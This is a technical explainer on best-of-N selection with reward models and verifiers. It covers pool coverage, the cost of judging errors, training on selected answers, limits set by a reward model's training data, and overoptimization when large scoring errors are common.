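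The formula applies to a single problem, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it greatly overestimates the ceiling. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, measured a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH, a set of competition problems. A single draw was correct 15.8% of the time, 16 draws included a correct answer for 46.3% of the problems, and 64 draws did so for 59.8%. If every problem had a success rate of 15.8%, 16 draws would have covered 93.6% of them and 64 draws nearly all. The measured coverage is lower because the model solves some problems on most attempts and others so rarely that 64 attempts are not enough.

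Pool coverage can nevertheless keep rising as more samples are drawn. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that it often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real software issues, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-sample system at the time. Automatic tests can check such fixes, so a correct one can be picked out for most of the issues where the pool contains one. For tasks without automatic checks, majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples.

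### How much of the ceiling a reward model reaches

In early work, Cobbe and colleagues found that choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, probably because it memorized the correct final answers before it learned to recognize good reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so a fairly coarse judge was already useful at this level. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, with most of the gain coming from the first 100.

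*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how quickly judging errors eliminate the available gain. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 school mathematics problems. Hou checked each solution exactly against the reference answer, then randomly flipped a fixed share of the verdicts.

| How one of the 32 solutions is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 20.9% |
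| By a check of the format only | 21.3% |
| By a verifier with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| By a verifier with 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| By majority vote | 45.5% |
| By a verifier with 10% flipped | 53.1% |
| By a perfect verifier | 77.2% |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time achieves only 57% of the possible improvement. If the generator solves a problem on one attempt in ten, a pool of 32 solutions contains about three correct ones and 29 wrong ones. The verifier passes 90% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, or about 2.9 of each, so a solution chosen from those that pass is correct about half the time. Drawing more solutions does not help, because both groups grow at the same rate. For the chosen solution to be correct 90% of the time on this problem, the verifier would need an error rate of about 1.2%.

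Real reward models don't make mistakes at random, and their scores are finer than pass or fail. Their gains therefore depend on which generator they judge, and vary widely around the averages from Gan and colleagues. On MATH-500, Gan and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 43.6% to 61.2%, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 79.2% to 83.3%. It raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 51.6% to 63.3%. A verifier trained only on step labels lowered that model's accuracy to 46.0%, although it raised accuracy for the other five generators.

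Other measurements show a similar gap. On logical reasoning problems, the process verifier in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) beat majority voting on average when choosing among eight solutions, but fell far short of oracle selection. For code, *TIPCODER* (2026) found that stronger, code-oriented reward models generally closed more of the gap between the original answer and the oracle's choice. A poor judge may close almost none of that gap. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a language model without access to the tests chose among 16 programs per problem. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%, although the judge became much more likely to approve the program it had chosen.

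Sometimes even a perfect selector would gain little because the candidates rarely differ. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) examined pools of five answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In 87.5% of the pools all five answers were the same letter, and a perfect selector would have gained only three percentage points over the first answer. One language model used as a selector corrected five of the 18 cases where the first answer was wrong and another was right, but it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 15 others. It made this mistake on only 5.3% of the correct first answers, but there were 283 of them, so it lost more correct answers than it gained.

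The judge can also solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares this with selection on questions about videos. In some cases the judge was more accurate when it answered directly than when it read the candidates first, and it used less compute. In the study's main setting, selection was worthwhile only when the pool left room for improvement and the judge was clearly stronger than the generator and came from a different model family. These results cover only one kind of task, but a developer with access to a stronger model should make the same comparison before committing to a pool of candidates.

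### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's 2024 results for its o1 model show selection working at a large scale. According to the tutorial *Reasoning & test-time compute*, o1 scored 74% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with one sample, 83% with a consensus of 64 samples and 93% when re-ranking 1,000 samples. The gain from 83% to 93% cannot be attributed to ranking alone, because the number of samples also rose from 64 to 1,000.

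Anthropic described similar experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. According to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, Anthropic's researchers sampled several independent lines of reasoning and chose one by majority vote, by asking a second language model to check the work, or with a learned scoring function. Research & Development World lists AIME 2024 scores of 61.3% and 80.0%, and *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* identifies 80.0% as the result with parallel sampling.

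The clearest account of a scoring model in use is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic reported that it scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, averaged over ten trials without extra compute at test time. With parallel attempts, its "high compute" score was 82%. According to Research & Development World, the system discarded any patch that broke the visible regression tests, and an internal scoring model chose among the rest. The whole procedure added about five points, some of which came from the tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, a university research group, used a similar procedure for the same kind of task. It generated ten candidate edits, kept the top three by a vote of model-written tests, and chose between them in a dedicated step.

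More recent headline results rely less on selection. According to the reference page *SWE-bench*, the 2026 score for Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, 93.9%, is an average over five trials with default sampling, so it describes a typical single attempt. Even a perfect selector could add only about six points.

### Training on the selected answers

Best-of-N generates and scores N answers every time someone sends a prompt. Developers can instead do this work once, during training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they draw N answers to each training prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and train the generator on the kept answers as if they were human demonstrations. The tuned model then needs only one draw per prompt, but it also learns any undesirable traits that the reward model scores highly. Meta used best-of-N answers in this way for Llama 2, as Beirami and colleagues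 note.

A looser rule would keep the first acceptable answer instead of the best one. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) compared these two rules and a random choice, with five candidate lines of reasoning per training example. When the best candidate was kept, results improved consistently as the number of candidates rose from one to three to five.

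Best-of-N distillation tunes a model so that a single draw from it follows the same distribution as the highest-scored of N draws from the original model. The target probability of an answer is its original probability multiplied by N · u^(N−1), where u is the probability that the answer outscores another draw. A developer can estimate u from the fraction of other draws the answer outscores. N can be any number from one upwards, not only a whole number. BoNBoN, a method that Ousherovitch and Tewari discuss, fine-tunes a model to approximate this distribution.

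Ousherovitch and Tewari themselves keep the pool at deployment and train the generator to make better use of it. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing up the probability of a correct answer even when a pool would almost certainly contain one already. Their training objective for pool coverage multiplies the usual gradient by

N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

For N = 16, this weight is 0.93 when the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 0.40 at 10% and about 0.0002 at 50%, so training concentrates on problems for which the pool still lacks a correct answer. On MATH, the version trained for 64 draws was correct on 13.5% of single draws instead of 15.8%, but its pools of 64 contained a correct answer for 67.6% of problems instead of 59.8%. The extra correct answers help only if the judge can identify them.

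Training can also tolerate more judging errors than selection can. Hou used the same noisy verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning. With 10% of the verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from an exact verifier, compared with 57% for selection. Training averages random errors over many answers and updates, whereas best-of-N depends on a single choice. Systematic errors don't average out, and when the format check was the reward, the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time but kept only 16% to 30% of the gain in accuracy.

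### What the comparison on bit strings proves

A developer with a fixed amount of data could train the generator on good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or train a reward model and use best-of-N. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025; presented at AISTATS 2026) compares the two mathematically in a setting simple enough for proofs. An answer is a string of T zeros and ones, and a fixed target rule determines each bit from the prompt and the bits before it. Fine-tuning uses n correct strings to pick, from a set of candidate rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes in predicting the next bit. Best-of-N uses n strings from an unchanged generator, each marked right or wrong, to fit a reward model built from the same set of rules. For every prompt, the generator must have some minimum probability α of producing a right answer, which is an assumption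 about pool coverage.

Fine-tuning has the advantage when the set of rules contains the target rule and the training strings follow it exactly. Its error then shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/n, multiplied by a measure of how rich the set is, where T is the answer length and n is the amount of training data. If only the last bit of an answer counts, best-of-N can need data proportional to T, however many candidates it chooses from, because a reward model trained only on verdicts about the last bit has to learn the whole chain of bits behind it. Lengthening the answers from 100 to 1,000 bits would then multiply the data best-of-N needs by ten, while the data needed to guarantee a given error with fine-tuning would grow by half. If the verdict covers the whole string, best-of-N also depends on T only through its logarithm.

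The result changes when the set does not contain the target rule. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case with two available rules, one of which would get the last bit right on every prompt. Fine-tuning always picks the other rule, no matter how much data it has, and gets the last bit wrong every time. During training the model predicts each bit from the correct preceding bits, but in use it predicts from its own output, so one early mistake can make all the later bits wrong.

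Best-of-N cannot fail so completely, provided that the reward model is accurate enough. Let κ be the share of the generator's answers that the best available reward model misjudges. Best-of-N succeeds whenever the pool contains a right answer and the reward model misjudges none of the N candidates, so with enough data its failure rate is at most about

N · κ + (1 − α)^N.

The first term grows as N increases, while the second shrinks. With α = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the best choice is N = 22, which guarantees a success rate of only about 68%. Reducing κ to 0.001 and increasing N to 44 raises the guarantee to about 95%. These are worst-case figures, but they agree with the finding in Hou's experiment that a judge needs a very low error rate when correct answers are rare.

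In the last case, the set contains the target rule, but the demonstrations reach the right last bit by different routes, much as a mathematics problem can have many valid solutions. Fine-tuning can then need an amount of data proportional to T, because it trains the model to predict every bit of every route. The guarantee for best-of-N with a finite set of rules does not depend on T. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that imperfect fit also explains why verifiers overtook fine-tuning in the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues. They expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-N as models become more expressive, especially for long answers.

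The proofs are about the number of examples needed, not their cost. A fine-tuning example is a complete correct answer, whereas a best-of-N example is a generated answer with a single mark. Where marking is much cheaper than writing, a developer could afford many more best-of-N examples, which might outweigh the method's worse dependence on length. The analysis also assumes only one generated answer per training prompt, while Cobbe and colleagues used 100, and Somerstep and colleagues leave open how much the additional answers would help.

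## How does its training data limit what a reward model can judge?

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons or labels, but developers use it to score prompts and answers from outside that set. Suppose it was trained on comparisons of short answers to cooking questions, all generated by one small language model. It would then be unfamiliar with a question about tax law, or with a cooking answer from a different model that is five times as long and full of headings. The quality of the answers can be unfamiliar too. If every candidate is better than the best training example, the reward model has to rank them by distinctions that the comparisons may never have tested.

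### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

In the most direct test, unfamiliar answers reduced a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated source texts, their summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked how often a reward model for English summaries still gave the higher score to the summary that people had preferred.

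| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in its verdicts and the share that are right. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the source texts. In their survey, Liu and colleagues attribute the 65.7% figure to random word changes, but it comes from translation.

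In a separate test, LeVine and colleagues changed words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. This robustness is partly a weakness, because a model whose accuracy hardly depends on the source text cannot be checking the summary against it.

Changing the generator can greatly affect how well a reward model selects answers, even when the prompts stay the same. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested the Eurus reward model on choosing among programs for the coding problems in MBPP+. Its results were 1.1 percentage points below their peak with 32 candidates from Llama 3 8B, but 17.8 points below with 32 from Claude 3 Haiku. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished.

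Two reward models that do equally well on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared scalar reward models with implicit ones, which take their scores from tuned generators. The scalar model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on new examples from the training dataset, but in over 90% of those on other datasets. It also remained more accurate when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the answers, by generating new ones with Llama 3 8B. The implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most, but these figures are not an estimate for reward models in general.

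A verifier can become less accurate when the subject or difficulty of the problems differs from its training data. Liu and colleagues describe a process verifier trained on mathematics that transferred well to physics and chemistry but did much worse on psychology and history. Verifiers trained on school and ordinary competition problems also become less accurate on harder ones, though they can still be useful. In one experiment, a vote weighted by a verifier trained on easy problems beat plain majority voting on harder problems by 8 to 10%.

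The apparent difference between new data and the training data is a poor guide to how much accuracy a reward model will lose. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested LLaMA reward models on 69 shifts between training and test data. The models did very well on the shifts designed to be extreme, but often failed on prompts that offered $100 or a free personal trainer for an incorrect answer. This was partly because they tended to prefer low-perplexity answers, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. In many subjects the better answer is also the more predictable one, so this preference can pass for good judgement until the models are tested on cases where the better answer is less predictable. Several techniques improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but they were still close to chance or worse on 6 of 15 such tests.

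### When every candidate is good

Best-of-N is most useful when a reward model can tell a very good answer from a good one, and this is where some judges are weakest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for a prompt and then uses to grade answers. The rubrics agreed with a stronger reference judge on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers, but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. (Two answers can get the same grade, so 50% is not necessarily the chance level.)

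Some of this gap would exist even with perfect training coverage, because two excellent answers usually differ less than two mediocre ones. But the examples used to revise the rubric also mattered. Agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 42.2% when the language model revised its rubric after seeing one pair of good answers, to 45.8% after one pair of excellent answers, and to 49.2% after four pairs of excellent answers.

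*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models often give clearly different scores to equally good answers, even though the top models agree with annotators on 94% of the comparisons in RewardBench and 84% in RewardBench 2. This is harmless for a single choice if the answers really are equally good, but harmful when a generator trains on the scores, because the generator can learn to exploit whatever feature causes the differences.

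### How far errors can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formal definition of training coverage. Let D(x, y) be the probability of prompt x and answer y in the reward model's training data, and D′(x, y) their probability in use. Let e be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the scores on the training data. In use, the average score then differs from the average true reward by at most C · e, where

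C = √( average of (D′/D)² over the training data ).

If use matches training exactly, C is 1. If some kind of answer occurs in use but never in training, D is zero for that kind of answer and the bound gives no guarantee.

C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. In WebGPT's training data, 98% of the comparisons were for questions from one Reddit forum. If half of the questions in use came from elsewhere, and the other 2% of the training data were a fair sample of them, the prompt factor would be √(0.98 · 0.51² + 0.02 · 25²), or about 3.6.

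Tang and colleagues developed the bound for reinforcement learning, but it also applies to best-of-N. Best-of-N makes an answer that outscores a share u of the generator's output N · u^(N−1) times as likely. The answer factor is then N/√(2N − 1), or 2.9 for a pool of 16 and 11.3 for a pool of 256, even if the reward model learned from the same generator's ordinary answers. Selection alone therefore returns mostly answers of a quality that was rare in the training data.

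The error grows by these worst-case factors only if it is concentrated on the rare prompts and answers. A developer usually cannot measure e from comparisons alone.

### Why the comparisons must be connected

Suppose annotators compare answer A with B and answer C with D, and prefer A and C. A reward model might fit these preferences by scoring A and C at 2 and B and D at 1. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D would fit them equally well, but would put C far ahead of A. Repeating the same two comparisons any number of times would not show whether A or C is better. Comparing B with C would link the two pairs.

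Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this idea into a measure that they call connectivity. Let f and g be two scoring functions that the reward model could learn, and let Δf be the difference that f gives between two answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is the lowest value, over all choices of f and g, of

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs) / (average variance of f − g over the answers the model will judge).

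The numerator measures how much f and g disagree about the compared pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the answers in use. In the example, f could be the original scores and g the scores after adding 10. They agree on both compared pairs but not on A and C, so the numerator is zero and so is the connectivity. If all four answers are equally likely in use, comparing them in a chain (A with B, B with C, C with D) gives a connectivity of 0.78. Comparing A with each of the others also uses three distinct pairs but gives 1.33, and comparing all six pairs gives 2.67.

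A reward model doesn't need a comparison for every answer it scores, because it learns from features that answers share. But it learns little about a feature that hardly differs between the compared answers, even if that feature varies among the answers it later scores. For example, if none of the training answers cites a source, the comparisons contain no information about how much an accurate citation is worth.

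Accuracy also depends on the margin, which is the true difference in score between two answers. If the margin is 2 and the reward model's estimate of it is off by 1.5, the order is still right. With a margin of 0.5, the same error could reverse it. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds for any positive number k:

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − constant · complexity / (k² · connectivity).

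The complexity term grows with the range of scoring functions the model could learn and shrinks as the number of comparisons increases. Better-connected comparisons can therefore make up for having fewer of them. In experiments on synthetic data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

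The researchers then trained four versions of a linear scoring layer on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. They tested all four on prompts and answers from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, using a Skywork reward model to label the test pairs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
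| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of Reddit comparisons, has the smallest margins but yields higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, plausibly because its connectivity is high. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and its accuracy is the highest. This pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to test a theory with two explanatory variables. PKU-SafeRLHF also does about as well as HH-RLHF with only a quarter of the connectivity. The safety datasets' labels may reflect different qualities from UltraFeedback's, which would lower accuracy regardless of connectivity.

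More training data cannot correct every error in a reward model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. Editing the rejected answer to make the preferred one breaks this condition, which may be a drawback of synthetic pairs that differ in a single respect. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula could fit the preferences and 6.6 points when it could not.

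### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much true reward a given amount of comparison data can buy. They found that the best achievable gain scales roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the generator's own output that the selection may cause. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

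Their theory treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The gain over an average answer is then at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M. For K, it starts from the fact that choosing answers without any information about their rewards gains nothing on average. A standard inequality for KL divergence limits how far a budget of K can move this average. For every positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2) and sum to σ√(2K).

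The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that was never compared gains nothing on average. Even with the exact reward of every compared answer, the best possible choice is the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

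This upper limit can nearly be reached. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes about M comparisons and ranks them completely. For large budgets, choosing the best suitable answer from this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Noise in the verdicts does not change the form of the rule.

A developer could in principle use the rule to choose how many candidates to generate. If p were 0.001, 600 comparisons would support a divergence of 0.79 nats, which best-of-N reaches with about five candidates. With 300,000 comparisons, this would rise to 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 candidates. But p is an idealized measure of how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The theory also assumes that comparing some answers gives no information about others, while real reward models are useful because they can score new answers.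 The case for the rule therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA served as the gold reward model and labelled the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used these labels to train proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any pool size. Then they fitted the formula a + b · f(M) to these peaks, with four candidates for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains:

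| Proxy model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Growth proportional to M or √M is clearly wrong. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish √log M from log M, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured √log M. The fits were about as good when the researchers replaced best-of-N with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. They also held up even though the gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed.

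The two functions are hard to tell apart because both change so little. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. Which fit is correct matters little in practice, because under either one, doubling the largest dataset would add only about a tenth of what the 500-fold increase gained.

The experiments leave open how best to use a fixed number of labels. Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may therefore come as much from the wider range of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The training and test prompts also came from the same source, and the answers from the same generator, so the results show the value of more data when training coverage is already good. Data that fill a gap in coverage could help more.

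### Labelling the current generator's answers

The simplest way to make a reward model familiar with a generator's answers is to label some of them for training. Developers call this on-policy labelling because papers often call the generator a policy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a judge and used its verdicts to train a generator by reinforcement learning. A judge trained on the current generator's answers led to better results than one trained on answers from elsewhere. It also beat untrained judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison measures the generator after training rather than best-of-N selection, but in both cases the judge has to rank several answers from one generator.

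Given the bound from Tang and colleagues, it may help to label some of the selected answers as well. If half the training answers are ordinary draws and half are best-of-N winners, no winner can be more than twice as likely in use as in training, so the answer factor is at most √2 for any N. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because the retrained reward model will choose somewhat different winners. The labels also become outdated, and a new generator may need new ones.

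Some judges can score a generator's answers without having been calibrated on them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed one such judge while a 1.7-billion-parameter generator was trained by reinforcement learning, which kept changing its answers. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's calibration error was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for a more conventional judge built on the same model, which also hadn't seen the generator's answers during calibration. The first judge's average score never rose above the generator's true accuracy. The test used questions with known answers, where a judge can be right about an unfamiliar answer by working out the solution.

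### Choosing which pairs to label

Annotators' time is expensive, so developers would like to label the most informative pairs first. Many methods choose the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this can waste labels. Suppose the estimated difference is 3.0 ± 2.0 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. These methods would choose the first pair because its estimate is less precise, but its whole interval, from 1.0 to 5.0, is positive, so the order of the two answers is already clear. The second pair's interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either answer could be better.

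Their method picks the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|,

which is −1.0 and 0.3 for these two pairs, so it asks about the second. They also analyse a simple case with d unrelated score differences, all equal to 1 except for one small difference ε. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, choosing by width needs d/ε² labels and their method needs d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. Zhao and Jun also report improvements on real preference data, in both reward model accuracy and best-of-N.

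The goal in this analysis is to order every pair correctly, including near-ties. Best-of-N loses little when it confuses two nearly equal answers, so some of the labels used on near-ties could be more useful on other pairs. The method also chooses only from pairs the developer has already collected. If none of them cover tax law, labelling them in a better order will not help the reward model judge answers on that subject.

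### Adding languages, cultures and subjects

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test with 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, written in each culture's language. For each prompt, a judge must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, a general-purpose Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, averaged 76.5%, and the best scalar reward model averaged 73.0%. Judges generally did better, and differed less from one another, in languages with more available text.

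A reward model's score in English can be a poor guide to its score in other languages. The scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 77.5% on the English prompts, six points more than the Qwen model, but 64.3% on the Vietnamese prompts, 14 points less than the Qwen model. Results on CARB also strongly predicted how well a reward model would choose among 16 answers in other multilingual tests of cultural knowledge, while results on a benchmark translated from English predicted this only weakly. A translated prompt is still about the culture it came from, so translating English training data may leave the same gap.

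Most of the reward models tested relied more on surface features, such as the language of the text or an explicit mention of a culture, than on whether the content suited that culture. Zhang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a generative judge that writes culturally specific criteria before its verdict. They found that this judge relied less on surface features.

Training on more subjects also helps. Liu and colleagues describe process verifiers that generalized better after training on synthetic problems from law, philosophy and biology as well as mathematics. But they note that most such methods help only with the kinds of difference between training data and later data that the developers anticipated when they built the dataset.

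Generative judges are a possible alternative because they can use the underlying language model's knowledge. But it is unclear whether their lead over scalar models grows on unfamiliar material. In experiments that Liu and colleagues collected, that lead was about nine points on unfamiliar physics questions, four on unfamiliar programming problems and seven on familiar mathematics problems.

### Can the scores reveal an unfamiliar answer?

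A reward model would be more useful if its output showed when not to trust it. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect translated text from the level of the scores, using −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂) for two answers with scores r₁ and r₂. They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random unfamiliar example as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was 73% for translated summaries, 63% for translated source texts, and 77% when both were translated. One likely weakness is that Bradley–Terry training does not fix the level of the scores for each prompt, so a low level can have causes other than unfamiliarity.

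The model's confidence is not a much better warning. As LeVine and colleagues changed more and more words in the summaries, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, which caught up only when the text was close to nonsense. A reward model is thus most overconfident about slightly unfamiliar answers, which are also the ones it is most likely to receive in practice.

A wide spread of scores can be a sign of unfamiliar material. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave a reward model multiplication problems with very large random numbers, which its training data were unlikely to contain. Its scores varied much more than on familiar prompts. But scores also vary when some candidates are better than others, so the spread within one pool is hard to interpret.

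Disagreement between several reward models has a better theoretical basis. Connectivity is low when two scoring functions can agree on the training comparisons and still disagree about the answers in use. If a developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, a large disagreement about a new answer suggests that the data do not determine its score. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that start from the same language model may generalise beyond the data in the same way. If they all give polished code high scores, they will agree on a high score for a polished program that doesn't work. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that combining reward models makes them harder to exploit but does not eliminate exploitation.

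## Why can a larger pool lead to a worse choice?

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 5% of the time. The reward model ranks its answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores above all the correct ones, perhaps because of an unusual format. Best-of-N returns one of these overrated answers whenever the pool contains any, which happens in 1% of pools of 10, 63% of pools of 1,000 and 99% of pools of 5,000.

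The method therefore succeeds when the pool contains a correct answer and no overrated one, which has a probability of 0.999^N − 0.949^N:

| N | 1 | 10 | 77 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer returned | 5.0% | 39.8% | 90.8% | 36.8% | 0.7% |

Success peaks at N = 77 candidates. Beyond that, the selected answer's proxy score keeps rising while its true reward falls, a pattern called overoptimization. Only 0.2% of random pairs of answers include an overrated one, so the flaw would barely show in an ordinary accuracy test.

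*Whether or Where?* gives a general version of this argument. If a flaw affects only the top-scoring share δ of a generator's answers, it can change the average true reward of best-of-N by at most (1 − (1 − δ)^N) times the width of the reward scale. The flaw therefore has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so an accuracy curve still rising at N = 100 is weak evidence about accuracy at N = 10,000.

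### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

Real scores contain errors of every size, not just a rare large one. If true reward and error are independent and both normal, as in the earlier normal model, a larger pool never hurts. But the winner's true reward rises more slowly than its score as the pool grows. Gao and colleagues call the resulting loss regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

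That changes when large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose 20% of answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. An answer with a score of 10 is either a good answer with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly good. If the errors have a heavy tail, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is only weak evidence that the answer is good. The table gives the share of good answers at each score for normal errors, Laplace errors (whose probability falls off like e^(−|x|)) and errors from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail.

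| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 40% | 21% |

The winner's score grows without limit as the pool grows, so the columns also show where best-of-N ends up. *Whether or Where?* proves the pattern for any true reward on a bounded scale with independent error. As the pool grows, the winner's expected true reward approaches the maximum under normal error and levels off above the generator's average under Laplace error. Under heavy-tailed error it returns to that average, so it rises and then falls if any smaller pool had helped. A stronger correlation between score and true reward delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

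True reward can keep rising until the pool is very large before it starts to fall. In simulations with pools of up to 512, it peaked and then declined for t distributions with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, at all six levels of correlation tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline there too.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for true rewards with no upper limit, under a slightly different selection rule, which accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted answers grows without bound if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. It returns to the generator's average if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a lighter tail than the error.

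They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores. The scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. The first two results are mildly reassuring, but each score is the sum of true reward and error, so a light-tailed total suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. The sample also provides little information about answers rarer than one in 16,000.

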